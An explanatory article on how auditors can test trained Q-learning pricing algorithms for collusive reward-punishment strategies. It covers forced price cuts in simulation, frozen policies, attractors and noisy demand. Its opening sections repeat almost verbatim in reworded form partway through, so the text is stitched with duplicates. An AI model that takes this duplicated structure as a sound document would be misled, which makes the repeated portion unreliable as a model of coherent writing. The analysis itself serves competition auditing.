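# Testing learned pricing policies for reward-punishment strategies by forcing a price cut in simulation

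## Pricing algorithms and what counts as a reward-punishment strategy

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets the price of a product without a person deciding each change. Airlines and hotels have used them for decades, and sellers on online marketplaces have adopted them quickly. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. Older programs follow rules that a person wrote. Newer ones can use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries prices, records the resulting profit, and shifts towards the prices that earned more. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the algorithm observes to a price.

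When researchers train two such programs against each other in a simulated market, prices often settle well above the competitive level, even though nobody has told the programs to cooperate and they exchange no messages. One possible explanation is that each program has learned to respond to a rival's price cut in a way that makes cutting unprofitable. Another is that both programs have failed to discover a price cut that would have been profitable. An auditor who has the trained policies, whether at a competition authority or at the firm itself, can try to distinguish these explanations by forcing one program to cut its price in simulation, tracking what both do next, and reading the policies directly.

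### Why high prices do not settle the matter

The usual definition of collusion in this field comes from the economist Joseph Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019). Under this definition, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a price above the competitive level and punish it for departing from that price. Collusion produces high prices, but high prices can also have other causes. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby the government for a price floor. Their prices end up above the competitive level, but the firms are not colluding, because no firm's price today affects what its rivals will charge tomorrow.

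Harrington compares collusion to a contract that no court will enforce. The penalty for breach has to be severe enough that each firm does better by complying, and credible, meaning that it is in the other firms' own interest to carry it out. "Punishment" here means an effect on profit and doesn't imply anger or intent, so the term can apply to a pricing algorithm that is just a table of numbers.

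This distinction matters in practice for learning algorithms. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, whose algorithms chose quantities rather than prices. The algorithms held output below the competitive level, which raises prices, and restricted it even more when they had no memory of past actions and gave no weight to future profit. An algorithm without memory cannot punish a rival for its past actions, so those high prices probably reflected a failure to learn. A firm would presumably replace an algorithm that missed so much profit, and Calvano and colleagues argue that such a program could hardly become an antitrust concern.

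More recent work keeps the two-part test. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) treats collusion between algorithms that observe each other's prices as high long-run profits together with a learned form of reward and punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, are stricter about the second part. They require that the strategy prescribe a path of prices and respond to departures from it in a way that makes departing unprofitable. They do not require that it respond only to price cuts, since a rule that reacts to any departure could still enforce the path.

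### The standard test market

Most of the evidence comes from one simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues set up for their 2020 experiments. Two firms sell one product each and choose their prices at the same moment, period after period, with no final period. The products are imperfect substitutes, and a buyer may also buy neither. Demand follows the logit formula, which economists often use in empirical work. For firm 1 it reads:

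q₁ = exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here q₁ is the share of buyers who choose firm 1, p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a₁ and a₂ measure the quality of the products, and a₀ measures the appeal of buying neither. The parameter μ governs how different buyers consider the products; the smaller it is, the more customers a price cut takes from the rival. In the baseline, both products have quality 2, a₀ is 0, μ is 0.25, and each unit costs 1 to supply. A firm's profit in a period is therefore (p − 1) × q.

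The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, 1.473, at which neither firm can raise its profit for the period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, 1.925, maximizes the two firms' combined profit. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the exact profits at both prices and notes that profit is 51 percent higher at the monopoly price. The remaining rows of the table follow from the demand formula.

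| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 |
| Firm undercuts a rival at the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 |
| Firm at the monopoly price suffers the undercut | 1.925 | 1.66 | 0.200 |
| Both charge the lowest price available | 1.428 | 1.428 | 0.204 |

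The price of 1.66 in the third row is the static best response to a rival's price of 1.925, meaning that it maximises the firm's profit in the current period. Any collusive arrangement has to overcome the incentive to cut the price to this level.

The algorithms choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, about 0.039 apart. This range runs from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price, and neither of those prices is exactly on the grid. The discount factor, δ, is 0.95, so a unit of profit next period counts for 0.95 of a unit now. Each algorithm has a memory of one period. Its state, the information its policy uses to choose a price, is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last period, which gives 225 possible states. One period of memory is enough to make punishment possible, because the policy can base its next price on the rival's last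 price.

### How Q-learning produces a policy

The algorithms in this market use Q-learning, which Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, describes as the current standard in research on algorithmic pricing. Each algorithm keeps a Q-table with one row for every state and one column for every price, or 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Each cell holds the algorithm's estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then always charging the price with the highest estimate. After training, the learned policy is to charge the price with the highest entry in the current state's row.

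Suppose that in state s the algorithm charges price p, earns profit π, and arrives in state s′. It then revises the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest Q-value in row s′]

The learning rate α sets the weight given to new experience. Calvano and colleagues use 0.15 in their main experiment, so each update combines 85 percent of the old estimate with 15 percent of the new one. The bracket adds the profit just earned to the discounted value of the algorithm's new position. Because the discounted value reflects future profits, a price cut that leads to low profits later can receive a low value even if it was profitable at first.

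An algorithm that always charged the price with the highest value in its table would never learn what the other prices earn. In period t, it therefore picks a price at random with probability ε = e^(−βt) and otherwise follows its table. In the main experiment β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the chance of a random price is 67 percent after 100,000 periods and below 2 percent after a million. Calvano and colleagues start every cell at the discounted profit that the price would earn against a rival pricing at random. They stop a training run once the highest-valued price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. This takes from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how long exploration lasts.

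Frick explains why learning to collude takes so long. Visiting every cell of an algorithm's table 20 times through random choice alone would take only about 67,500 periods. But an algorithm cannot learn collusion from a rival that prices at random, because such a rival does not respond to anything, so the best reply to it involves no cooperation. The algorithms can discover the value of keeping prices high only while both mostly follow their tables but still sometimes depart from them. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) concludes that such learning is too slow to take place in a real market. A firm would more plausibly train the algorithm in simulation and then use the finished policy, which an auditor can also copy and test.

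### Two scales for measuring the outcome

Researchers report how far prices or profits have risen on two scales that look alike. The profit gain is

(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit),

so that 0 stands for the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 1 for joint monopoly. The price index has the same form with prices in place of profits: (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) in the standard market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use this second scale under the name "collusion index".

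The price index and the profit gain can differ widely for the same outcome. If both firms charge 1.776, one of the 15 grid prices, the price index is 0.67 but the profit gain is 0.87, because profit rises more slowly as prices approach the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues report an average profit gain of 0.85 in their main experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market under a somewhat different training schedule, report an average price index of 0.668. These outcomes are close, although comparing the two numbers directly would suggest that the second set of algorithms colluded much less.

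Small values of the profit gain also need careful interpretation, because the exact Nash price is not on the grid. Two firms competing as hard as the grid allows would show a profit gain of about −0.02 if they settled on the grid price just below the Nash price, and about 0.12 if they settled on the one just above.

### What a punishment has to achieve

The simplest punishment in economic theory is the grim trigger, which goes back to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). Each firm charges the collusive price until one deviates, after which all firms charge the Nash price forever. The threat is credible because charging the Nash price is each firm's best response when the others charge it.

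Punishment need not last for ever, and a short calculation gives the length that is required. Write C for a firm's profit per period when both keep to the collusive price, D for its profit in the period in which it undercuts, and P for its profit in each of the T periods of punishment, after which both firms return to the collusive price. From period T + 1 onwards the firm earns C whether it has cut or not, so those periods drop out of the comparison. Keeping to the collusive price is at least as good as cutting if

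C + C × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T) ≥ D + P × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T),

and rearranging gives

δ + δ² + … + δ^T ≥ (D − C) / (C − P).

The left side is the number of punishment periods, each discounted for the delay. The right side is the one-off gain from the price cut divided by the loss in each period of punishment.

In the standard market, with the monopoly price as the collusive price and the Nash price as the punishment, the best price cut gains a firm 0.412 − 0.3375, or about 0.074. Each period of punishment loses it 0.3375 − 0.2229, or about 0.115. The ratio of gain to loss is 0.65, so with δ at 0.95, one period of punishment is enough to make the cut unprofitable. Hunold and Werner, in *Algorithmic Price Recommendations and Collusion*, derive the same condition for a market in which three firms sell an identical product and the cheapest takes every customer. The collusive profit is 100, a firm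 that undercuts earns 270, and the punishment profit is 10, which gives a ratio of 1.89. Two periods of punishment are worth 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85, slightly less than the ratio, so the punishment must last three periods, which are worth 2.71.

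## Pricing algorithms and what counts as a reward-punishment strategy

A pricing algorithm is a computer program that sets a product's price without a person deciding each change. Airlines and hotels have used such software for decades, and sellers on online marketplaces have adopted it quickly. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count from 2015 in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had already automated their pricing. Older programs follow rules that a person wrote, while newer ones can use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries prices, records the resulting profit, and shifts towards the prices that earned more. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the algorithm uses to choose a price based on what it observes.

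When researchers train two such programs against each other in a simulated market, prices often settle well above the competitive level, even though nobody has instructed the programs to cooperate and they exchange no messages. Each program may have learned to respond to a rival's price cut in a way that makes cutting unprofitable, or both may have failed to discover a profitable price cut. An auditor who has the trained policies, at a competition authority or at the firm itself, can try to distinguish these explanations by forcing one program to cut its price in simulation, tracking what both do next, and inspecting the policies directly.

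### Why high prices do not settle the matter

Much of this research takes its definition of collusion from Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019). Under that definition, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a price above the competitive level and punish it for departing from that price. High prices can have other causes. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby the government for a price floor. Their prices end up above the competitive level, but they are not colluding, because no firm's price today affects what its rivals will charge tomorrow.

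Harrington compares collusion to a contract that no court will enforce. The penalty for breach must be severe enough that each firm does better by complying, and credible, meaning that the other firms have an interest in carrying it out. "Punishment" here describes an effect on profit and implies no motive, so the term can apply to an algorithm that sets prices from a table of numbers as well as to a human manager.

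The distinction matters in practice for learning algorithms. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, whose algorithms set quantities rather than prices. The algorithms kept output below the competitive level, which raises prices, and the effect was even stronger when they had no memory of past actions and placed no weight on future profit. An algorithm without memory cannot punish a rival, so the high prices probably reflected a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon discard a program that optimised so badly, and that it was unlikely to become an antitrust concern.

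More recent work keeps both parts of the definition. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) defines collusion between algorithms that observe each other's prices as high long-run profits together with a learned form of reward and punishment. For the second part, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, require a strategy to prescribe a path of prices and to respond to departures from it in a way that makes them unprofitable. They do not require it to respond only to price cuts, since a rule that reacts to any departure could still enforce the path.

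### The standard test market

Much of the evidence comes from one simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues set up for their 2020 experiments. Two firms sell one product each and choose their prices at the same moment, period after period, with no final period. The products are imperfect substitutes, and a buyer may also buy neither. Demand follows the logit formula, which economists often use in empirical work. For firm 1 it reads:

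q₁ = exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here q₁ is the share of buyers who choose firm 1, p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a₁ and a₂ measure the quality of the products, and a₀ measures the appeal of buying neither. μ measures how different the products seem to buyers; the smaller it is, the more customers a price cut takes from the rival. In the baseline, both products have quality 2, a₀ is 0, μ is 0.25, and each unit costs 1 to supply. A firm's profit in a period is therefore (p − 1) × q.

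The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, 1.473, at which neither firm can raise its profit for the period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, 1.925, maximizes the two firms' combined profit. According to *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price raises each firm's profit by 51 percent. The first two rows below use figures from that paper, and the others follow from the demand formula.

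| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 |
| Firm undercuts a rival at the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 |
| Firm at the monopoly price suffers the undercut | 1.925 | 1.66 | 0.200 |
| Both charge the lowest price available | 1.428 | 1.428 | 0.204 |

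When the rival charges the monopoly price of 1.925, a firm maximises its profit for the current period by charging 1.66, its static best response. This earns it 0.412, and a collusive arrangement at the monopoly price has to deter firms from cutting their price to earn that profit.

The algorithms choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, about 0.039 apart. Neither landmark price is exactly on this grid. The discount factor, δ, is 0.95, so a unit of profit next period counts for 0.95 of a unit now. Each algorithm has a one-period memory, so its state, the information its policy conditions on, is the pair of prices the two firms charged last period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. One period of memory is enough to make punishment possible, because the policy can respond to the rival's last price.

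### How Q-learning produces a policy

The algorithms in this market use Q-learning, which Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, describes as the current standard in research on algorithmic pricing. Each algorithm keeps a Q-table with one row for every state and one column for every price, or 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Each cell holds the algorithm's estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then charging the price with the highest estimate in every later period. The policy can be read directly from the table, since it is to charge the price with the highest entry in the current state's row.

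Suppose that in state s the algorithm charges price p, earns profit π, and arrives in state s′. It then revises the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest Q-value in row s′]

The learning rate α sets the weight given to new experience. Calvano and colleagues use 0.15 in their main experiment, so each update combines 85 percent of the old estimate with 15 percent of the new one. The new estimate, in brackets, is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the state the algorithm has reached. This second term can give a low value to a price cut that leads to low profits later, even if the cut earned a high profit at first.

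An algorithm that always charged the price with the highest value in its table would never learn what the other prices earn. The algorithm therefore explores by picking a price at random with probability e^(−βt) in period t, and otherwise follows its table. In the main experiment, β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the chance of a random price is 67 percent after 100,000 periods and below 2 percent after a million. Calvano and colleagues initially set every cell in the table to the discounted profit that the price would earn against a rival pricing at random. They stop a training run once the highest-valued price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. Runs typically take between about 400,000 periods and several million, depending on how long exploration lasts.

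Frick explains that learning takes so long because both algorithms must follow their tables often enough for their responses to each other to matter. Visiting every cell 20 times through random choice alone would need only some 67,500 periods, but an algorithm cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random. Such a rival does not respond to anything, so the best reply to it involves no cooperation. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experimental study that lets people hand their pricing to a Q-learning program, concludes that this kind of learning is too slow for a real market. A firm would more plausibly train the algorithm in simulation and then use the finished policy, which an auditor can also copy and test.

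### Two scales for measuring the outcome

Researchers report how far prices or profits have risen on two scales that look alike. The profit gain is

(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit),

so that 0 stands for the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 1 for joint monopoly. The price index has the same form with prices in place of profits: (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) in the standard market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use this second scale under the name "collusion index".

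The same outcome can score much lower on the price index than on the profit gain. If both firms charge 1.776, one of the 15 grid prices, the price index is 0.67 and the profit gain is 0.87, because profit flattens out as prices approach the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues report an average profit gain of 0.85 in their main experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who trained 1,024 pairs in the same market under a somewhat different schedule, report an average price index of 0.668. The outcomes in the two studies are probably close, although comparing these two numbers directly would suggest that the second set of algorithms colluded much less.

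A profit gain of 0.1 is not a sign of collusion, because the price grid alone can produce a gain that large. Two firms that settled on the grid price just below the Nash price would have a profit gain of about −0.02, while two that settled on the grid price just above it would have a gain of about 0.12.

### What a punishment has to achieve

The simplest punishment in economic theory is the grim trigger, which goes back to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). Each firm charges the collusive price as long as every firm has done so. After any deviation, all firms charge the Nash price forever. The threat is credible because charging the Nash price is each firm's best response when the others charge it too.

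Punishment need not last for ever, and a short calculation shows how long it must last. Write C for a firm's profit per period when both keep to the collusive price, D for its profit in the period in which it undercuts, and P for its profit in each of the T periods of punishment, after which both firms return to the collusive price. From period T + 1 onwards the firm earns C whether it has cut or not, so those periods drop out of the comparison. Keeping to the collusive price is at least as good as cutting if

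C + C × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T) ≥ D + P × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T),

and rearranging gives

δ + δ² + … + δ^T ≥ (D − C) / (C − P).

The left side is the number of punishment periods, each discounted for the delay. The right side is the one-off gain from the price cut divided by the loss in each punishment period.

In the standard market, with the monopoly price as the collusive price and the Nash price as the punishment, the gain from the best price cut is 0.412 − 0.3375, or about 0.074. The loss per period of punishment is 0.3375 − 0.2229, or about 0.115. The ratio of gain to loss is 0.65, so with δ at 0.95 one period of punishment is enough to make the cut unprofitable. Hunold and Werner, in *Algorithmic Price Recommendations and Collusion*, derive the same condition for a market in which three firms sell an identical product and the one with the lowest price takes every customer. There the collusive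 profit is 100, a firm that undercuts earns 270, and the punishment profit is 10, so the ratio is 1.89. Two periods of punishment give 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85, which falls just short of the ratio, so three are needed.

In the standard market, a learned punishment could therefore be brief and mild and still deter a price cut. One period in which both firms charge about 1.56, well above the Nash price, would be enough to cancel the gain from undercutting the monopoly price. This calculation assumes that the firm that cut its price accepts the punishment and then returns to the collusive price. If the punishment is the Nash price, the firm can do no better than that. But a learned policy's responses vary with the state, so a longer series of cuts may be profitable against it even where a single cut is not.

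For the grim trigger, the sum on the left has infinitely many terms and equals δ/(1 − δ). The condition then holds for any δ above about 0.39, which agrees with the threshold of roughly 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues give. When they retrained their algorithms with lower values of δ, the profit gain fell from over 0.80 to 0.16 at δ = 0.35, much as expected if the prospect of punishment had been keeping prices high. But the result matches the theory only loosely. At δ = 0.35 a grim trigger could still support prices around 1.78, and δ also enters the Q-learning update, so lowering it changes how the algorithms learn as well as the discounted loss from punishment.

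Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, showed that the most effective symmetric punishments have a "stick-and-carrot" form, in which firms charge prices so low that they earn less than at the Nash price, and possibly lose money, before returning to collusion. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that firms carry out the punishment, even though it hurts them too, because failing to do so would prolong it and delay the reward. In the standard market, such a punishment can be only slightly harsher than Nash pricing, since two firms charging the lowest price on the grid still earn 0.204 each, hardly less than the Nash profit.

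Calvano and colleagues never observed a grim trigger among their trained algorithms. They reason that random exploration would eventually set it off, and both firms would then charge low prices until further exploration happened to end the punishment. A strategy with temporary punishment is better suited to these conditions, and the Q-learning program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* learned one that punishes a deviation for a single period. A policy needs only one period of memory to do this. It could, for instance, charge the high price if both firms charged the high price or both charged the Nash price in the previous period, and charge the Nash price otherwise. If both firms follow this policy, a price cut leads to one period at the Nash price, after which both return to the high price.

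Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that the standard 225-state table can represent punishment strategies by writing two such policies. The forgiving policy charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. The grim policy follows the same rule but stays at the Nash price permanently after charging it once. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, the forgiving policy punished for exactly five periods and the grim policy never stopped.

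Researchers disagree about whether pricing algorithms learn reward-punishment strategies in training. Calvano and colleagues concluded from forced price cuts that they do. Den boer and colleagues object that strategies without any reward or punishment can produce the same price pattern, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find no working punishment mechanism in the policies they trained. An auditor only has to determine whether one particular policy responds to a price cut by the rival it faces in a way that costs the rival more than the cut earns, and whether that response is what keeps the price high.

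## Preparing the simulation: frozen policies and their long-run prices

### Obtaining the policy that is in use

The audit starts from a snapshot, which is a copy of the policy at one moment. For a Q-learning algorithm this can be the whole Q-table, but the audit can be done with less. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, assume that an authority can submit a state and receive the price the policy would charge there, perhaps through a test system that the firm runs. The authority must also know what the policy conditions on, which prices it can choose, how far back its memory goes and how one state leads to the next. It doesn't need the source code or the training data.

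Calvano and colleagues point out that agencies and courts can subpoena a pricing algorithm and test it in a replica of its industry, which they cannot do with a human manager. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 already allows the Competition and Markets Authority to require a specified demonstration or test, or a change in a firm's usual conduct. This power is part of the Act's digital markets regime, not a general power to investigate cartels.

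Eschenbaum and Meylahn add that the authority must verify that the policy it queries is the one setting prices in the market. The authority can check this by submitting each state in the firm's pricing log to the snapshot and comparing the answers with the prices the firm charged. This check covers only the states that occurred. If two firms have kept their prices unchanged for a year, the check can confirm only one of the policy's 225 entries, and the responses to a price cut are all among the other 224. Evidence about those has to come from sources such as the firm's deployment records or queries to the live system.

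### What freezing reveals and hides

The auditor freezes a policy by switching off learning and random exploration, so its table never changes. If two prices tie for the highest value in a state, the auditor has to copy the algorithm's tie-breaking rule. Calvano and colleagues' algorithm takes the lower price.

Without freezing, the test could alter the policy. Suppose two algorithms have settled at the monopoly price in the standard market, where a steady profit of 0.3375 per period is worth 0.3375 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.75. The auditor forces one of them to cut its price to 1.66, and the other's profit drops by 0.1375 to 0.200. With a learning rate of 0.15, the other algorithm's estimate for the monopoly price falls by about 0.02, or by more if the new state is worth less than the old one. If its estimate for another price in the same row was less than 0.02 below the monopoly price's, a single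 forced cut has changed its policy. The auditor can then no longer separate the response the algorithm had already learned from what it learned during the test.

A frozen policy shows what the algorithm would do in any state on the day of the snapshot, but not how it would adapt if a rival kept undercutting it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that frozen play is the case that matters in practice, because firms deploy policies they have trained offline. This is convincing if the firm doesn't update the policy after that. If the algorithm keeps learning in the market, a punishment found in the snapshot may be gone a month later, or a new one may have formed. Comparing snapshots from different dates would show whether the policy is still changing. The auditor can also repeat the simulation with learning switched on, using the firm's own settings, and report the two results separately.

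### Listing the states

With n firms, m possible prices and a memory of k periods, there are m^(nk) states. Each firm's Q-table has m cells for every state.

| Market | States | Cells in each Q-table |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, 15 prices, one period of memory | 15² = 225 | 3,375 |
| Three firms, 15 prices, one period of memory | 15³ = 3,375 | 50,625 |
| Two firms, 15 prices, two periods of memory | 15⁴ = 50,625 | 759,375 |
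| Two firms, 100 prices, one period of memory | 100² = 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The auditor needs the price each policy sets in every state, and all four of these markets have few enough states to list in full. But five firms with two periods of memory would have 15¹⁰ states, or about 577 billion. An auditor could test a sample of them, although Eschenbaum and Meylahn warn that sampling may miss the off-path responses that matter. They also doubt that firms would use such large tables, since learning from them would be as hard for an algorithm as reading them would be for an auditor. A real policy is more likely to depend on a short summary of past prices.

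The list of states must account for everything the policy conditions on. In one variant, Calvano and colleagues let an outside firm enter and leave the market at random, and they included its presence or absence in the state. With two permanent firms, there are 3,375 states for periods after the outsider was active and 225 for periods after it was absent, or 3,600 in total.

### Choosing a rival and a demand model

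The snapshot gives one firm's price in each state. To simulate the market, the auditor also needs a policy for the rival and, for some purposes, a model of demand and costs.

| Finding | Rival's policy | Demand and cost model |
|---|---|---|
| The price the policy charges in a given state | Not needed | Not needed |
| Where prices settle and how long a response lasts | Needed | Not needed if states contain only prices |
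| The price index | Needed | Needed for the Nash and monopoly prices |
| The profit gain, and whether a price cut pays | Needed | Needed |

An error in the demand model can make a profitable cut look unprofitable, but it does not change the simulated price path if the policies observe only prices. The auditor can therefore record the path once and recalculate profits under a range of plausible demand parameters. Demand also determines which price is the static best response, and so which cut to force. To avoid relying on a single estimate, the auditor can force each lower price on the grid in turn.

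The obvious rival to simulate is the policy the other firm actually uses. If the authority holds only one firm's policy, it can use the rival that policy was trained against in simulation or write a simple one. The long-run price depends on both policies, so the same policy may settle at a very different price against a rival from another training run.

### Running play until it repeats

If neither frozen policy randomises, play is deterministic, so each state leads to exactly one next state. Running for 225 periods from any of the 225 states produces 226 entries, counting the starting state, so at least one state must appear twice. From its second appearance, play repeats everything that followed the first. The repeating part is the attractor, which is either a single price pair that leads to itself or a cycle of several pairs. The basin of an attractor is the set of all states from which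 play reaches it. Every state belongs to exactly one basin, and the auditor can find all the basins by following play from each state.

Two simple strategies show why the starting state matters. Let H be a high price on the grid and L a low one. If both firms punish any departure from H with a single period at L, then (H, H) leads to itself, (L, L) leads to (H, H), and the other 223 states lead to (L, L). (H, H) is therefore the only attractor, and its basin is all 225 states. If both firms instead follow a grim trigger, (H, H) is still an attractor, but its basin contains only itself. The other 224 states lead to (L, L) and stay there.

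An auditor who started the grim-trigger pair from a random state would almost certainly see low prices and conclude that the firms were competing. The simulation should start from the prices seen in the market, and the auditor should also list the other attractors. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that the potential for this kind of error is common in theory but rare among trained algorithms. In a small version of the standard market with three prices, 27 of the 28 equilibria that look competitive when play starts in their largest basin also have a separate high-price attractor of the grim-trigger kind. But in 97.7 percent of the 1,800 pairs they trained on a 15-price grid, play from the final state of training led to the attractor with the largest basin.

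Trained pairs usually have only one attractor. Calvano and colleagues report that every state led to the same long-run prices in 92 percent of their 1,000 training runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a single attractor in 914 of their 1,024 pairs. Their pairs averaged 1.13 attractors, compared with 3.39 for pairs of randomly filled Q-tables. When a pair has only one attractor, prices return to it after any forced change, whether a cut or an increase.

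In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, 64.3 percent of runs ended at constant prices, with the two firms charging the same price in 27.7 percent of all runs and different prices in 36.6 percent. Another 23.8 percent ended in a cycle of two price pairs, and 11.9 percent in a longer cycle. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the two-period cycles may be movements around a target price that is missing from the grid. The longer cycles may reflect a failure to coordinate fully, and their average profit gain was 0.79, compared with 0.86 for constant prices.

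When the policies settle into a cycle, the long-run price is the average over the whole cycle. The response to a cut can depend on when in the cycle it comes, so Calvano and colleagues force a cut at every point and average the results. After the cut, play may rejoin the cycle out of step with the undisturbed path. A period-by-period comparison of the two paths would then show a difference forever, even though the pair had returned to its old behaviour. It is safer to test whether play has re-entered the same set of states.

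### Whether training had finished

Frozen play always settles, even if the policies were still changing when the auditor copied them. Calvano and colleagues guard against copying too early by requiring 100,000 periods without a change, and they abandon a run that has not met this criterion after one billion periods. Nearly all runs met it, after about 850,000 periods on average at the midpoint of the learning settings they tried.

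A policy can meet this criterion just because exploration has almost ended. Two million periods into a run with the main experiment's settings, the chance of a random price is about 0.03 percent, so an algorithm makes only about 28 random choices in the next 100,000 periods, too few to test the policy's responses in 225 states. Half of an algorithm's random choices fall within the first 173,000 periods, while its rival is still choosing at least half of its prices at random. Some off-path entries in a stable table may therefore reflect experience from when the rival behaved quite differently than it does at the end of the run.

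Other studies stop training after a fixed number of periods. Eschenbaum and Meylahn stop after one million, before exploration has died out. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stop after two million and restart play from a random state every 10,000 periods. They also trained five more pairs under the 2020 stopping rule and repeated their tests. Their main findings held, but five pairs are too few to measure how much the stopping rule affects the results.

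### Separating a price cut from bad luck

Demand fluctuates in real markets, and how this affects the simulation depends on what the policies observe. When Calvano and colleagues let demand vary at random, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to 80 percent with small shocks and 70 percent with larger ones. The algorithms still conditioned only on past prices, so once frozen they would follow the same price path whatever the demand, and only their profits would vary. If a policy instead conditions on sales or on a market price, a demand shock changes the state, which changes the firms' next decisions. A state can then have several possible successors, and play may never settle into one cycle, so the auditor has to measure averages over a long run instead.

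*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) studies a market of this second kind. Two firms with no production costs sell the same product and choose quantities rather than prices. The market price is d − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities and d is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Each firm would produce 100 under competition and 75 under full collusion. Each policy observes only last period's market price, which can take 37 values, and chooses among 15 quantities, so its Q-table has 37 × 15 = 555 cells.

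In this market, a low price can have more than one cause. If both firms produce 80 and demand is high, the price is 310 − 160 = 150. If demand then turns low, the price falls to 130. It also falls to 130 if demand stays high and one firm raises its output to 100. The policies cannot distinguish the two cases, so they respond to both in the same way.

The algorithms still reached an average profit gain of 76 percent. To separate the effect of hidden output from that of random demand, the researchers also trained algorithms under the three other combinations:

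| What the policy observes | Fixed demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' past quantities | 84.16% | 79.72% |
| Only the past market price | 89.60% | 76.25% |

Random demand lowered the profit gain by 4.4 percentage points when the algorithms could see each other's output, and by 13.4 points when they could see only the price. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the 8.9-point difference to imperfect monitoring. With five demand levels spread between 250 and 350, the monitoring effect roughly doubled, but the profit gain was still 72 percent.

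Individual policies varied a great deal, but on average output rose smoothly as last period's price fell. This allows a price war to end gradually even though the policy has a memory of only one period. Suppose, to simplify, that demand stays at 300 and each firm produces 80 when the last price was 140, plus a quarter of any shortfall below 140. After a price of 120, each firm produces 85 and the price rises to 130. Each then produces 82.5, and the price rises to 135. The punishment fades as the shortfall halves every period. A rival's expansion and a fall in demand lead to the same price war, so low prices in market records do not show that a firm departed from a collusive arrangement. Responding to a fall in demand in this way can still be part of a reward-punishment strategy, because if the policies ignored low prices whenever demand might be the cause, a firm could expand its output and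 escape punishment.

When Calzolari and colleagues forced deviations, they held demand fixed at either its high or its low level. In both cases, output rose after the deviation and gradually returned to its earlier level, though the punishment was milder when demand was high. Holding demand fixed isolates the response to the deviation but leaves out the demand shocks that would normally occur during a price war.

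A paired simulation keeps those shocks. The auditor draws a sequence of demand levels and runs the market on it twice, once with the forced deviation and once without. The difference between the two paths in each period is the effect of the deviation under that sequence, which the auditor then averages over many sequences. In the two-level market, the difference between two unpaired runs in any one period has a standard deviation of about 14 price units from demand shocks alone, so reducing the standard error to half a unit would take about 800 runs of each kind. With paired runs, the direct effect of the shocks cancels exactly, and only their interaction with the deviation remains. If a policy also randomises its own choices, the two runs should share those draws too. Each source of randomness needs its own sequence, so that an extra draw in one run does not shift all the later ones.

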